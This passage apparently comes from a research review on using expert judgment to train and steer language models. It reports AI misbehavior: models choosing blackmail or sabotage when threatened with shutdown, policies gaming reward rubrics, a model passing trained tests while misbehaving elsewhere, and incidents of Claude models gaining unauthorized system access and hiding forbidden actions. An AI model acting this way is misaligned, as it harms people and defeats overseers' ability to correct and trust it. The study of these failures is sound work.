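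In the last two training iterations, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and its marks agreed well with the experts' in quality checks. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the experts had marked by then, so it is unknown how much expert marking the procedure avoided. The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier used to train the model.

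The success may be hard to repeat outside mathematics. A proof contains everything needed to decide whether an objection to it is valid, but a research plan doesn't contain the result of the experiment it proposes. Repeated analysis also helps only with mistakes the verifier has some chance of noticing. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model's critique of its own work cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

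### Satisfying the wording

A policy can learn to meet the criteria without getting better at the task. In the bicarbonate example, one sentence of warning about correcting too fast adds 0.31 to the reward, whatever dose the answer recommends. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests and added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and this seemed to help.

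Better rubrics delay the point at which further training makes a policy worse. When Zhang and colleagues extended training in medicine and finance, policies trained with the first rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Policies trained with rubrics refined on varied strong answers declined only late in training. The rubrics that Ye and Benton generated from expert feedback stopped being useful sooner.

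Judges also disagree about what a criterion means. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), models decided whether an answer refused, warned of danger or told the user to be careful, which is much simpler than deciding whether a research plan is feasible. The researchers had expected every pair of judges to agree on at least 85 percent of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on only 77 percent. A policy trained against either model would learn that model's reading of the criterion, which may differ from what the expert meant.

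### Judges without the expert's skill

The wording of a prompt can also change how strict a judge is. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could recognize unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B caught 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts had judged unsound and accepted all of the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups rose only from 53 to 65 percent, so most of the apparent improvement in catching unsound proposals came from rejecting more proposals overall, both sound and unsound.

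Baig and colleagues give the most detailed picture of what model judges miss. On their benchmark, TASTE, the best model reached 60 percent, against an estimated 77 percent for people. To build it, they recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, spending about six minutes on it, and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. This took them about 90 hours in total, or about one hour for each of the 92 pairs in the final benchmark. A commenter on the benchmark's announcement doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion.

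In their first scores, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments they were strongly confident in after discussion. In 17 percent of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal. In another 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which a rubric could settle by fixing the weights. But in 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. Two such researchers would write different criteria, and a model judge would apply whichever set it was given.

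A written rubric helped the best model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 46 percent with no guidance and 60 percent with the rubric that the researchers had used. Adding examples of the researchers' preferences raised Kimi K3's score from 59 to 66 percent but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51 to 41. With 92 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so some of these changes may be due to chance. The models' explanations suggest that they used the examples to guess which techniques particular researchers liked, not to judge the proposals better.

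This skill doesn't seem to come with general ability. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks. Only Fable 5 scored higher than chance could easily explain, and only narrowly. More reasoning raised its score from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 percent at its highest.

Part of the weakness comes from identifiable biases. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs that answered the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three more correct verdicts.

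The second bias matters most for training. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it was right on 60 percent of all pairs, it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 whose proposals answered the same question. GRPO depends entirely on this kind of comparison, between outputs for the same prompt. Eighteen pairs are too few to measure the weakness precisely, but a policy trained on these judgments could easily learn to echo the question instead of proposing better research.

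## How far a small set of careful examples generalizes

A developer who doesn't trust a model judge can ask experts to write or choose a small set of excellent answers and fine-tune the policy on those, so nobody has to score outputs during training. But a thousand examples cover only a tiny part of what users will ask, so the method depends on how well the policy generalizes from them.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first well-known evidence that a small set of careful examples can generalize far. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves and took most of the rest from online forums and the how-to site wikiHow. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 new prompts, crowdworkers rated the model's response as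 good as GPT-4's or better in 43 percent of cases, and as good as DaVinci003's or better in 65 percent. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with human feedback.

Adding more examples of the same kind did little to improve the model. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, answer quality stayed flat as the training set from one group of forums grew 16-fold. Filtering out poor answers raised the average score by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6, and varied questions worked better than a set of only how-to questions. An expert with limited time should therefore write good answers to very different prompts and stop once new prompts resemble those already covered.

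LIMA learned some behaviors from very few examples. Its original training set contained no conversations, and in ten test conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent. Safety was harder to teach. With 13 examples of declining a harmful request, LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

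More human judgment went into the 1,000 examples than their number suggests. Each of the 400 answers from Stack Exchange had a score of at least 10, so visitors had cast at least 4,000 votes for them in total. The researchers also used 50 further prompts to decide when to stop training, because the usual automatic measure didn't track quality.

### Selecting behavior the model already has

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which of its learned formats to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of examples can be enough, because the examples only have to show which behavior the developer wants.

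Researchers argued about this for years without agreeing on what would count as "knowledge" or "format". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these words with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

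Here *T* is the task, *δ* the target score, *θ* the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ a program *P* that can run the model. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes the shortest program very short for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so each program the researchers found gives only an upper limit on it.

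Some of these limits are very low. The pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent on grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. An error-free comparison carries at most one bit, so about 4,400 of them could supply that much information if training wasted none of it. With experts who are right 77 percent of the time, it would take about 20,000 comparisons.

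The program's length doesn't measure the work of finding it, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many methods and settings with full training sets and kept the best results. A developer may still need many judgments to find the right 545 bytes of information.

Critics of the hypothesis cite a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that performance on many tasks keeps rising as fine-tuning data grows. The new measurements partly support them. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4 percent with a 151-kilobyte program, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. But SmolLM3, the smallest model, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score in mathematics. A small set of examples can therefore bring out most of what a model can do, but the rest may take far more. The difference between a good research plan and an excellent one may lie in that remainder, so developers who want excellent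 plans may need many more examples.

The hypothesis also suggests that experts should leave out facts the model hasn't already learned. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's choice of stylistic words, and that forcing new facts into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more. An expert's answer that relies on such facts may teach the model to make confident claims it has no basis for.

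### Demonstrations with and without reasons

A model that behaves well toward users may still behave badly when it acts on its own. Anthropic tests this with fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email, which reveals that an engineer plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. The model can use the affair for blackmail. In other scenarios, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 percent of cases on average.

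*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's misbehavior when using tools mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When Claude had to use tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, including from science fiction. Consistent with this explanation, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

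The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing unethical. Fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent.

Next the researchers changed how the assistant explained itself. They added instructions to its prompt to think carefully, act openly and oppose deception, then removed them before training, as in context distillation. The assistant's actions were as good as before, but its responses now discussed the ethics of the situation. In one transcript, it explained that changing performance data would falsify records, then planned to object openly to the unfair measure behind the problem. Training on such transcripts reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent. The results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts,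 so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

The third dataset had little in common with the test. In it, a user describes their own ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives advice without using tools. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold. It suggests automating only responses that are easy to reverse and have little impact, and asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

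| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Cases like the test, with reasons, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset about 28 times larger, and it did better on automated audits, which look for a much wider range of misbehavior than the three kinds of dilemma cover. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehavior on audits the researchers had kept separate from training. On an older version of Anthropic's audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall misbehavior score, ahead of the models trained on either size of the test-like dataset.

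Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same problem. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail there. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider it risky to train on cases that resemble the test, because the model then passes the test while still having the problem.

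The researchers suspect that training on advice works well because it teaches the model to reason about ethics, but they don't fully understand why it works. The quality of the answers clearly mattered. To make the dataset, Claude drafted each user's question and improved it, wrote a reply, and then rewrote the reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that final rewrite, the trained model misbehaved in 19 percent of cases, hardly better than with no training. Skipping the improvement of the questions raised the rate only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error.

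### Documents first, demonstrations second

Demonstrations show a model what to do, but several different reasons can usually explain them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage between pretraining and demonstrations to supply the reasons. In this stage, the model trains on a large and varied set of model-written documents that discuss a *model spec*, which is a document that describes how a model should behave.

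Li and colleagues tested how training examples generalize using chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things or for American things. One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by American values. Both then trained on the same chats. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

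Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this works. If *h* is a possible explanation and *D* the demonstrations, then

$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose an assistant that likes affordable things and one that likes American things are each 16 times as likely to produce the cheese chats as one with no particular preference. The starting probabilities in the table are invented.

| Explanation | At the start | Chats only | Documents only | Documents, then chats |
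|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes affordable things | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Likes American things | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| No particular preference | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first two explanations predict the chats equally well, so no number of chats can show which is right. The documents make one of them more probable beforehand, and the chats then raise its probability from 0.19 to 0.76. This fits the experiment, where models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed the intended values less strongly.

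Li and colleagues also used a version of the test with fictional dilemmas, in which a model that handles email finds out it may be replaced. Their spec explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, so they looked nothing like the test.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
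| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed for a given result, by about 40-fold for Qwen2.5 and 60-fold for Qwen3, or 10-fold for Qwen3 when the demonstrations included written reasoning. These figures come from one training run per setting and don't count the documents, which totaled 41 million tokens. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them.

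An expert writing a spec can add more rules or explain the existing ones. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal length. Both reduced misbehavior, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20 percent with bare rules, 12 percent with more detailed rules and 2 percent with explanations.

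Korbak and colleagues had already tried shaping values before fine-tuning in 2023, when they trained models on pretraining text labeled as good or bad. Shah and colleagues describe this approach in their agenda. The labels marked which existing text the model should imitate, whereas midtraining adds new text that gives reasons.

Kutasov and colleagues got a similar benefit from training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. This training reduced the rate of blackmail in one set of scenarios from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But a trained model's answers matched the constitution less well when it was asked what it believed than when it was asked what Claude believed, so the model hadn't fully taken on the character in the documents.

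A team at Google DeepMind found the methods harder to use. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports experiments on Gemini 3 Flash with four tests that differed from the training data. Training on example chats improved behavior on all four tests, and training on documents improved it on most. The team spent many weeks working on the documents before the documents helped, and early attempts badly damaged the model's other abilities. Some models could list the intended traits but didn't show them in conversation.

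The team also found a kind of error that an expert checking examples one at a time would miss. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each of their examples was reasonable on its own. But nearly every example contained a clarifying question, and the model learned to ask for clarification even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is. Their remedy was to have a language model read many examples together and list recurring patterns, then count how often each one occurs. A set of careful examples therefore needs some ordinary ones without the trait, and someone has to review the set as a whole.

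### Undoing broad misbehavior with 120 examples

Fine-tuning can also spread bad behavior further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws and not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model first suggested robbing a bank.

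The explanation resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones. A bad character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes the whole character more likely. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened it. Strengthening the feature directly in the normal GPT-4o made that model give malicious answers too, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

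If fine-tuning selects a character, a few good examples should restore the original one. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and gave malicious or unethical answers 17.7 percent of the time. Training it on 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate to 0.1 percent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training it instead on 140 examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

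Tennant, Timm and colleagues reproduced both the damage and the repair in a separate project, *Emergent misalignment and realignment*. A reader objected that the extra training might just make a model forget the harmful examples, without teaching it anything good. Training on unrelated health advice also worked, which fits this objection. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so it hadn't simply forgotten the harmful examples. The health advice seems to have stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects, but it left more of the habit of writing insecure code than the secure code did.

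Either way, 120 examples largely repaired the damage done by 6,000, probably because GPT-4o had already been trained extensively as a helpful assistant. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that models tend to return quickly to their earlier behavior after harmful fine-tuning, and that this tendency is stronger when the harmful data was narrow. The figure of 120 is therefore a poor guide to how many examples a developer would need to teach a model something new. Wang and colleagues also found that some kinds of misbehavior hadn't fully returned to their original level after 180 steps, or 720 examples at the same batch size.

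The same breadth makes mistakes in a small dataset dangerous. Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice. The models began giving malicious answers on other subjects once a quarter of the advice was wrong. With code, this happened once three-quarters of the examples were bad. A careful expert would not make that many mistakes. But the feature for morally questionable characters was already noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, before any test of the model's answers detected a problem. In a dataset the size of LIMA's, 5 percent would be 50 examples.

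Bad scores can do similar damage. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in a single field, such as law or car maintenance, and the model gave malicious answers in other fields. A reward model that consistently favors one kind of wrong answer could therefore harm a policy well beyond the prompts it scores incorrectly. The effect of bad examples also grew with model size, at least among models large enough to answer coherently. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models generalize more from each example, which would make expert mistakes more harmful and good examples more valuable.

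### Model-written tokens and expert judgments

The 28-fold reduction in tokens that Kutasov and colleagues report saved computing power, but it may not have saved any expert time. Claude wrote the large dataset as well as the dilemmas, advice and rewrites for the small one, and neither dataset required an expert to judge individual examples.

Using the smaller dataset would save expert time if a developer wanted people to check every example. The test-like transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the 85-million-token set contains about 28,000 transcripts. If the advice conversations averaged a plausible 1,500 tokens, the 3-million-token set would contain 2,000 conversations. At half an hour each, checking the large set would take about 14,000 hours and the small one 1,000, which is still more expert time than many projects have for supervision.

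People contributed to the advice dataset in ways that are harder to count. They wrote the constitution, the instructions for each step and pages of guidance on what makes a question realistic. They also tried many versions of the data and kept those that worked best, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as one of the most important parts of the project. Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many hours this took, so readers can't tell how much behavior each hour of human judgment shaped, or compare the method with a reward model trained on a known number of expert gradings.

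As with Constitutional AI, a short text written by people can guide a lot of training when the model already understands the subject. The final rewrite helped because Claude could judge how well a reply fitted the constitution. When the researchers instead selected transcripts using the preference model from Claude's ordinary training, the results were worse than with simple filtering for good actions. They think the preference model was poor at judging right behavior in these situations. The same problem would arise if a developer used this process for research proposals, because models that choose between proposals little better than chance would probably rewrite them without adding the expert's judgment.

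LIMA is better evidence about expert time, because people wrote or selected its examples. Zhou and colleagues say that constructing such examples takes considerable effort and is hard to scale up. If a careful answer takes an hour to write, 1,000 of them take about half a year of full-time work. That is less than the 3,750 hours that the 7,500 gradings in Ye and Benton's smallest fine-tuning budget would take, but a model trained only on demonstrations gets no information about its own mistakes.

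### Average behavior and rare failures

A model can behave well on average and still occasionally do something terrible. Zhou and colleagues noticed a mild version of this in LIMA, which usually answered well but could give a poor response because of an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt. For a model that acts on its own in many companies at once, a failure in one of every 100,000 tasks could matter more than its average score.

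Shah and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from guiding ordinary behavior. They call it robust training, and ask which tasks a developer needs to oversee for the trained model to do what people want everywhere. They also propose monitoring and access limits that should prevent severe harm even if training has produced a model with the wrong goals.

Recent experience at Anthropic supports their caution. In December 2026, seven months after the results on advice and documents, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentions attacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has examined four incidents in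 which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has used their techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so the models in these incidents probably had this kind of training. Nobody knows how often the same models would have misbehaved without it, so the training may still have helped. But the incidents show that a score of zero on a test of fictional dilemmas is weak evidence about rare events elsewhere, as Kutasov and colleagues warn.

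Checking for rare failures can take far more judgments than training. If a model fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent test cases, it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passes 300 tests could still fail in 1 percent of similar cases. To show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. If judging each test took five minutes, judging them all would take 25,000 hours, and the conclusion would apply only to situations like those tested.

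Experts can use their time better by looking for situations where the model is likely to fail than by judging random ones. Each failure they find can suggest new training examples. But the developer should keep some kinds of failure out of training and use them only for testing. Otherwise the model may be like Sonnet 4.5, which did well on the dilemmas it was trained on and worse on unfamiliar ones.

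## Guiding outputs at inference time

Expert judgment can also guide a model that has finished training. If an editor notices that a model's stories are full of clichés, a developer can add "avoid clichés" to the prompt the same day, without a training run. The disadvantage, as Tayal and colleagues point out, is that feedback at inference time changes only one piece of work, unlike feedback in training, which changes everything the model does afterward. The developer therefore has to send the guidance with every request, and a 1,000-token page sent with a million requests adds a billion tokens for the model to process.

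### Instructions in the prompt

An instruction takes an expert a minute to write and can apply to every output, so it requires less expert time than any other form of guidance. But models become less reliable as instructions accumulate. If a model follows each of *k* instructions with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability $p^k$. When *p* is 95 percent, the probability of following every instruction is 60 percent for ten instructions and 13 percent for forty.

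Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found that failures to meet different constraints are nearly independent. She had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. Each added constraint also made the others harder to meet, lowering the average pass rate per constraint to 92.2 percent of its previous level. Planning before writing made no difference. Letting a model correct its answer or try five times helped it meet only one or two more constraints.

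Counting words and avoiding letters are unusually hard for language models, so these figures probably understate how many ordinary instructions a model can follow in one prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tested simpler rules, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and found that the older GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules and still make 95 percent of the replacements correctly.

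In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, required words and similar features. By 80 rules, no response from any model satisfied all of them, whether the rules were in a table, a list or prose. This is a strict test, since a model that follows each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time would pass it in fewer than 2 percent of responses. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found the same pattern in programming, where models could still write working code but had more trouble following every rule in a style guide as the guide added more.

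How much it matters if a model misses an instruction depends on the instruction. A story that breaks one of 80 style rules may still be good, but a model must follow a rule against revealing patients' records every time. Shah and colleagues thought the fine-grained refusal policy was too long for a prompt. It would fit easily today, since some models can read a million tokens, but a model may not apply all of it reliably. A developer can include only the rules relevant to each request, but then needs a way to select them.

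### Rewriting the prompt from feedback

Experts don't have to word the instructions themselves. They can criticize outputs and let a language model turn the criticism into a better prompt. The best-known method for this is GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It works on systems that may use several prompts, for instance one for searching and another for answering:

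1. The developer divides the example tasks into one set for feedback and another for validation.
2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the original, and runs it on a few tasks from the feedback set.
3. An evaluator returns a score and written feedback on each attempt, such as an error message, a failed rubric criterion or a human grader's explanation.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt.
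5. If the new prompt scores higher on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole validation set.
6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

In step 2, GEPA keeps prompts that achieve the top score on at least one validation task, drops any that another prompt matches or beats everywhere, and favors those that lead on many tasks. It doesn't just pick the prompt with the best average, because repeated attempts to improve one prompt tend to get stuck. Across four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always rewrote the best prompt.

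The table compares GEPA with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on Qwen3-8B. An attempt is one run of the system on one task, including its score.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO, 24,000 attempts | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
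| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

Agrawal and colleagues say GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 attempts GEPA took to find its best prompt, though the run continued to 3,593. Over whole runs, GEPA used 3 to 13 times fewer attempts than GRPO.

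Most of those attempts served only to score prompts on the validation set. GEPA needed just 79 to 737 attempts from the feedback set to find its best prompts. For a developer who relies on experts, this division matters more than the total. At half an hour per attempt, an expert could judge the feedback attempts in about 40 to 370 hours, but scoring every attempt in a run would take 920 to 3,500 hours. Agrawal and colleagues suggest using a smaller validation set, but haven't tested this.

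The largest gains came where the original prompt explained very little. On HotpotQA, the system searches once, summarizes what it found and searches again. The original prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini explained that the second search should find what the first had missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the region. This kind of explanation may be all a model needs if it can already do the task but hasn't been told clearly what is wanted.

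A prompt can't give a model an ability it lacks, which may be why reinforcement learning beat prompt optimization on AIME and why prompt optimization helped so little in Ye and Benton's experiments. Their reinforcement learning runs also scored about 100,000 attempts, four times as many as the GRPO runs in the table. Training GRPO for longer might have narrowed GEPA's lead.

A written prompt can be reused with a different model. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over the six tasks from 53.0 to 62.0, without any new feedback. But prompts can also be fragile. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to search for harmful additions and found that a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76 to 10 percent. Most of the model's answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

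### Improving one piece of text at a time

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop that can improve a prompt or a single output. A language model writes a new version from the best one so far and all the earlier feedback. An evaluator then picks the better of the two and explains its choice. The loop carries the winner into the next round and adds the explanation to the feedback, whichever version wins.

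Feedback Descent's results were similar to GEPA's on the four tasks that both teams tested with Qwen3-8B. It scored higher on HoVer (60.0), slightly higher on IFBench (38.8), and slightly lower on the other two. It is less clear how many attempts it needed. Lee and colleagues describe all the budgets as matched, but they took the other methods' scores from the GEPA experiments, in which GRPO made 24,000 attempts and GEPA far fewer. The comparison therefore doesn't reliably show that Feedback Descent needs fewer attempts than reinforcement learning.

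Their experiment on designing drug molecules is more informative about the value of written feedback. The loop started with three simple molecules and ran for 1,000 steps. A simulation estimated how well each new molecule would bind to a protein, and the feedback described the molecule's chemical properties and compared it with known drugs. The table gives average scores over six proteins.

| What the language model received | Score |
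|---|---|
| Full feedback | 9.91 |
| Only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| No feedback, best of many samples | 8.13 |
| Feedback that belonged to other molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only which molecule was better hardly improved on having no feedback. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules, scored 8.90. Lee and colleagues also report that performance declines gradually when some of the feedback is wrong. The evidence is weak, because results were worse with a quarter of the feedback scrambled than with half on two of the three proteins they tested. The differences may be mostly chance.

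An expert evaluator's feedback on a prompt can benefit every later answer, but feedback on a research plan improves only that plan. Five rounds of the loop, at 45 minutes per comparison, would take almost four hours. This could be reasonable for a plan that will guide a year of work, but not for thousands of routine answers.

### Picking the best of several outputs

Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* outputs and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It takes no expert time beyond the judgments used to train the reward model, but every answer requires generating and scoring *n* outputs.

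The number of outputs limits how far this can move the policy. Give each output a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's outputs that score lower. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly over the ranks. The best of *n* outputs has a rank below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability $u^n$, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank *u* by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence:

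$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For *n* = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula is exact if no two outputs have the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it alongside bounds for other measures of distance. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds that the exact divergence can level off while the formula's value keeps growing as *n* increases. For instance, a policy with only two possible outputs, both equally likely, can't move further than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws.

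A flawed reward model makes a large *n* dangerous. Suppose one output in 100 contains a trick, such as lavish praise for the reader, that the reward model scores above everything else. If any of the *n* outputs contains the trick, the developer will deliver one that does. The last column of the table gives the chance of this. The third column gives the average gain in the reward model's score when there is no trick and scores follow a normal distribution.

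| Outputs per prompt | KL divergence in nats | Gain in standard deviations | Chance of delivering the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.8 | 92% |

Going from 64 outputs to 256 quadruples the computation and raises the score by half a standard deviation, but it also nearly doubles the chance of delivering the trick. This is over-optimization without any training. The formula also gives the number of outputs that corresponds to the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves. If the peak is at a distance of 2, the KL divergence is 2², or 4 nats, and the best *n* is about 150.

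A developer who finds that *n* is too high in best-of-*n* sampling can lower it at once, whereas a policy that has over-optimized during training is hard to repair.

### Steering the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. *Activation steering* changes these numbers directly. The simplest version takes texts that show a certain trait and texts that don't, averages the hidden states for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction **v**, which the developer adds to the hidden state while the model writes:

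$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

The number *α* sets the strength of the addition. If *α* is too small, the output doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. The addition takes almost no computing power and doesn't lengthen the prompt, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give their customers.

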